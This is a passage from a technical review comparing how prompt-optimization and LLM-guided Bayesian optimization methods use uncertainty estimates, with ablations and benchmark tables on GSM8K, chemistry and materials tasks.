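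The theorem explains why better features should help, and Lin and colleagues suggest that naming new ones each round reduces η. Their suggestion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. When they kept the first set of features throughout, final accuracy fell by 0.003, which is less than the 95 percent margin of error of 0.004.

### Predictions and uncertainty removed together

To test how much Bayesian optimization contributed, Lin and colleagues replaced the target points in step 5 with random ones. Average accuracy fell by 0.007 (margin of error 0.003). Skipping the revisions in step 6 lowered accuracy by 0.009. Bayesian optimization therefore helped, but random targets use neither the predicted scores nor the uncertainty. They often land where the Gaussian process predicts poor results, so a search that used only the predictions might have avoided the whole 0.007 drop.

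A fairer test would keep the Gaussian process and always choose the candidate with the highest predicted score. This greedy rule did as well as the upper confidence bound in Ramos and colleagues' catalyst searches, but it is not known whether it would do so in ReElicit.

Subtracting the 0.007 loss from ReElicit's average leaves 0.581, which is still ahead of APE and OPRO, so about half of the lead over APE remains without a surrogate to choose the targets. Asking for prompts with specified features may help simply by making the prompts more varied, and the model still sees the best earlier prompts when it writes new ones.

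### Learning from earlier problems

Another option is to learn how to estimate uncertainty from many other problems before the search begins. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting from Strings*, call their version Embed-then-Regress. A frozen language model, T5-XL, converts each candidate's description into an embedding. A second network reads the embeddings and scores of past trials and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a new candidate. During training, the true score y is known, and the network learns to minimize

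ln σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

This penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution. If a prediction is wrong by 0.10, the penalty is 8.6 for σ = 0.02, −1.8 for σ = 0.10 and −0.7 for σ = 0.50. Over many problems, the network should learn to output a σ close to the size of its typical errors. Its σ can also depend on the measured scores, so it could output a larger σ when neighbouring candidates score very differently, which a Gaussian process with fixed settings can't do.

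Using an upper confidence bound with κ = 1.8, the method did about as well as a strong Gaussian-process system on standard test functions and on 20 problems of tuning machine-learning systems. The network used on the tuning problems had trained only on synthetic functions, so what it learned carried over to quite different tasks.

However, the candidates were settings written as text, such as a list of parameter names and values, not prompts or procedures. Nguyen and colleagues mention prompt optimization only as a future application. They trained the network on a million synthetic problems with at least 100 trials in each example, which is easy when a formula supplies the scores. Scoring 100 million prompts on GSM8K would take about 130 billion model calls. Training on formulas might also work for prompts, but prompt scores may not behave like the scores from those formulas.

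A searcher can also fine-tune a language model on the measured scores and give its final layer a distribution over possible weights instead of fixed ones. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) reports that this surrogate found good molecules with each of three acquisition functions, while the results of rival surrogates depended heavily on which function was used. This gives some support to learning the uncertainty estimate on the task, although more accurate score predictions could also explain the result.

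### Uncertainty in a search over reasoning steps

The clearest experiment on adding uncertainty to a search comes from mathematical reasoning. A value model estimates how likely an unfinished solution is to reach the right answer. The search generates several possible next steps, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. If the value model underestimates a good solution, the search discards it permanently.

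In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) added an uncertainty estimate to a value model built on Mistral 7B. Ten small predictors share the model's internal representation, and each learns in training to cancel its own fixed random offset. The predictors mostly cancel their offsets on familiar kinds of solution, but on unfamiliar ones the offsets remain and the predictions spread out. The table gives coverage, the share of GSM8K problems for which at least one final solution is right.

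| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling without search | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with uncertainty | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The ordinary value model is the same network with the random part set to zero, so its mean predictions are identical and any difference in results comes from the uncertainty. With 16 solutions, using the uncertainty raised coverage from 85.8 to 90.5 percent. But repeated sampling without a value model reached 90.8 percent, so the uncertainty mostly recovered coverage that the search had lost. With a single solution, using the uncertainty made the results worse.

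The way a search uses σ also matters. Yu and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which draws one random value from each candidate's predicted distribution and keeps the candidate with the highest draw. Suppose candidate A has μ = 0.70 and σ = 0.02, and candidate B has μ = 0.62 and σ = 0.10. Ranking by μ + 2σ, an upper confidence bound with κ = 2, always puts B first, but Thompson sampling picks B only about 22 percent of the time. When Yu and colleagues ranked solutions by μ + σ instead, the search did worse than with the ordinary value model, possibly because the search keeps several solutions at once and this ranking can fill every place with the most uncertain ones.

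Thompson sampling did worse overall than expected improvement and the upper confidence bound in *LILO* (2025), a Bayesian optimization method that uses natural-language feedback. The randomness that Thompson sampling adds could have helped the mathematical search even if σ had been the same for every candidate, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

Their value model needed far more labels than a prompt search can supply. They generated 50 solutions for each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems and checked every final answer, which gave them about 370,000 labels. On MATH, a harder set of problems where the value model itself was poor, they found that adding uncertainty did not help.

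### Search without explicit uncertainty

Many successful prompt searches never compute σ. OPRO and PromptBreeder rely on a language model to propose varied candidates. GEPA, another evolutionary method, has a model rewrite the prompt after reading what went wrong on individual problems. It also keeps prompts that do best on different problems, so the search doesn't depend on the current best prompt. Defenders of these methods can argue that varied proposals already provide exploration, and that a detailed account of a failure is more useful to the search than a single score with an error bar.

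In *TextBO*, Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) give this argument a theoretical basis. Their method asks a model for N possible edits to a prompt and has a critic model pick the most promising. They prove that, under certain conditions, this imitates moving towards a higher upper confidence bound, with a κ that grows in proportion to √(ln N). A rough intuition is that the highest of several random draws tends to be further above the mean when the draws are more spread out. For a normal distribution, the highest of four draws averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 averages 1.77.

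In eight simulated advertising tasks, TextBO improved faster per evaluation than GEPA. But this result depends on the language model having something like a surrogate model's beliefs about untested prompts, and Lei and Cooper found that such beliefs change with the wording of the request.

Comparisons between methods with and without an uncertainty estimate σ are hard to interpret because the methods often receive different information. *GEPA* (2025) compares GEPA with MIPROv2, which uses Bayesian optimization to combine instructions and examples, and keeps their budgets within about 10 percent of each other. But GEPA learns from individual problems while MIPROv2's surrogate learns from scores, so the comparison can't show whether a surrogate's uncertainty is useful.

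*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods, each limited to 250 model calls, less than a fifth of what one full GSM8K evaluation takes. Over seven benchmarks and five models, OPRO averaged 61.5 percent, MIPROv2 61.0 and GEPA 59.9, compared with 59.0 for the initial prompt. MIPROv2 models uncertainty explicitly but showed no visible advantage over OPRO. GEPA returned the initial prompt unchanged in 86 percent of runs, typically because it used up its budget before selecting a better one. With 1,000 calls, it improved by 4.8 points on one model, so its poor result reflects the budget more than the lack of a surrogate. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) likewise reports that GEPA variants with 20 full validations instead of 30 led on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

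The best method in the 250-call comparison was Liu and colleagues' own BudgetAPO, at 63.5 percent. It has no surrogate, but it does estimate measurement noise. It first tests the initial prompt on 16 problems and computes the standard deviation of the scores on single problems. It then chooses how many problems to use for each comparison:

number of problems = (standard deviation / 0.10)²

A standard deviation of 0.48 gives 23 problems, and one of 0.23 gives five, which the method raises to its minimum of ten. In tests on one model, using 20 problems regardless of the noise reduced average accuracy from 71.6 to 69.8 percent, although about two thirds of that loss came from a single benchmark. This noise is aleatoric uncertainty, which a searcher can use to decide how precisely to measure a prompt but not which untested prompt to try. With a very small budget, it may be more useful than epistemic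 uncertainty.

### With and without a surrogate

Adding a surrogate to a language model has helped in several recent comparisons. *Large Discovery Models* tested a system in which a language model proposes candidates and a surrogate with uncertainty estimates guides which ones to refine and evaluate. Compared with a language model that only reflected on past results, the system found antibodies with 18 percent lower binding energy (lower is better) and improved a combined measure of several molecular properties by 62 percent. It beat ordinary Bayesian optimization on the molecular measure by about as much, so the language model and the surrogate each seem to contribute something the other lacks.

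*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the same agent with and without access to a Gaussian process. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, could ask the Gaussian process for predictions and suggested trials but made the final choice itself. Access clearly helped on unfamiliar functions with 12 and 16 numerical inputs, but those functions were random draws from a Gaussian process, which suits the surrogate unusually well. As in the ReElicit test, removing access also took away the predictions and the uncertainty estimates together. In some runs, the agent without access responded by writing its own Bayesian optimization program.

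Their simulated chemistry problems show why a searcher might want both a language model and a Gaussian process. In the search for good conditions for one reaction, the agent with both ended 0.5 percentage points below the best possible yield. Ordinary Bayesian optimization ended 1.3 points below it, and LLAMBO, which has no Gaussian process, ended 38.6 points below it. The language model quickly found a promising region from the description of the reaction, and the Gaussian process then refined the search within it.

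A language model that chooses candidates directly can also do well. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) compared five open-weight models with a Gaussian process that used expected improvement, using the same pools and starting points. The table shows the average number of trials needed to find the best material, with Gemma 4 31B as the language model. Gemma either saw all the remaining candidates at once or picked winners from groups of 20 until one was left.

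| Property sought (pool size) | Random | Gaussian process | Gemma, whole list | Gemma, groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (921) | 462 | 8 | 31 | 13 |
| Coercivity (921) | 448 | 92 | 210 | 390 |
| Steel strength (312) | 159 | 43 | 44 | 78 |
| Electrostrain (81) | 40 | 18 | 14 | 15 |

The Gaussian process did far better than Gemma on the two magnetic properties, Kerr rotation and coercivity, where three numbers describe each material. Gemma nearly matched it on steel and did slightly better on electrostrain. Grouping the candidates more than halved Gemma's trials on Kerr rotation but nearly doubled them on coercivity, and a searcher couldn't have known in advance which format to use. List order also mattered on the steel task, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never chose a material after the first 100, although Demir and colleagues had randomized the order.
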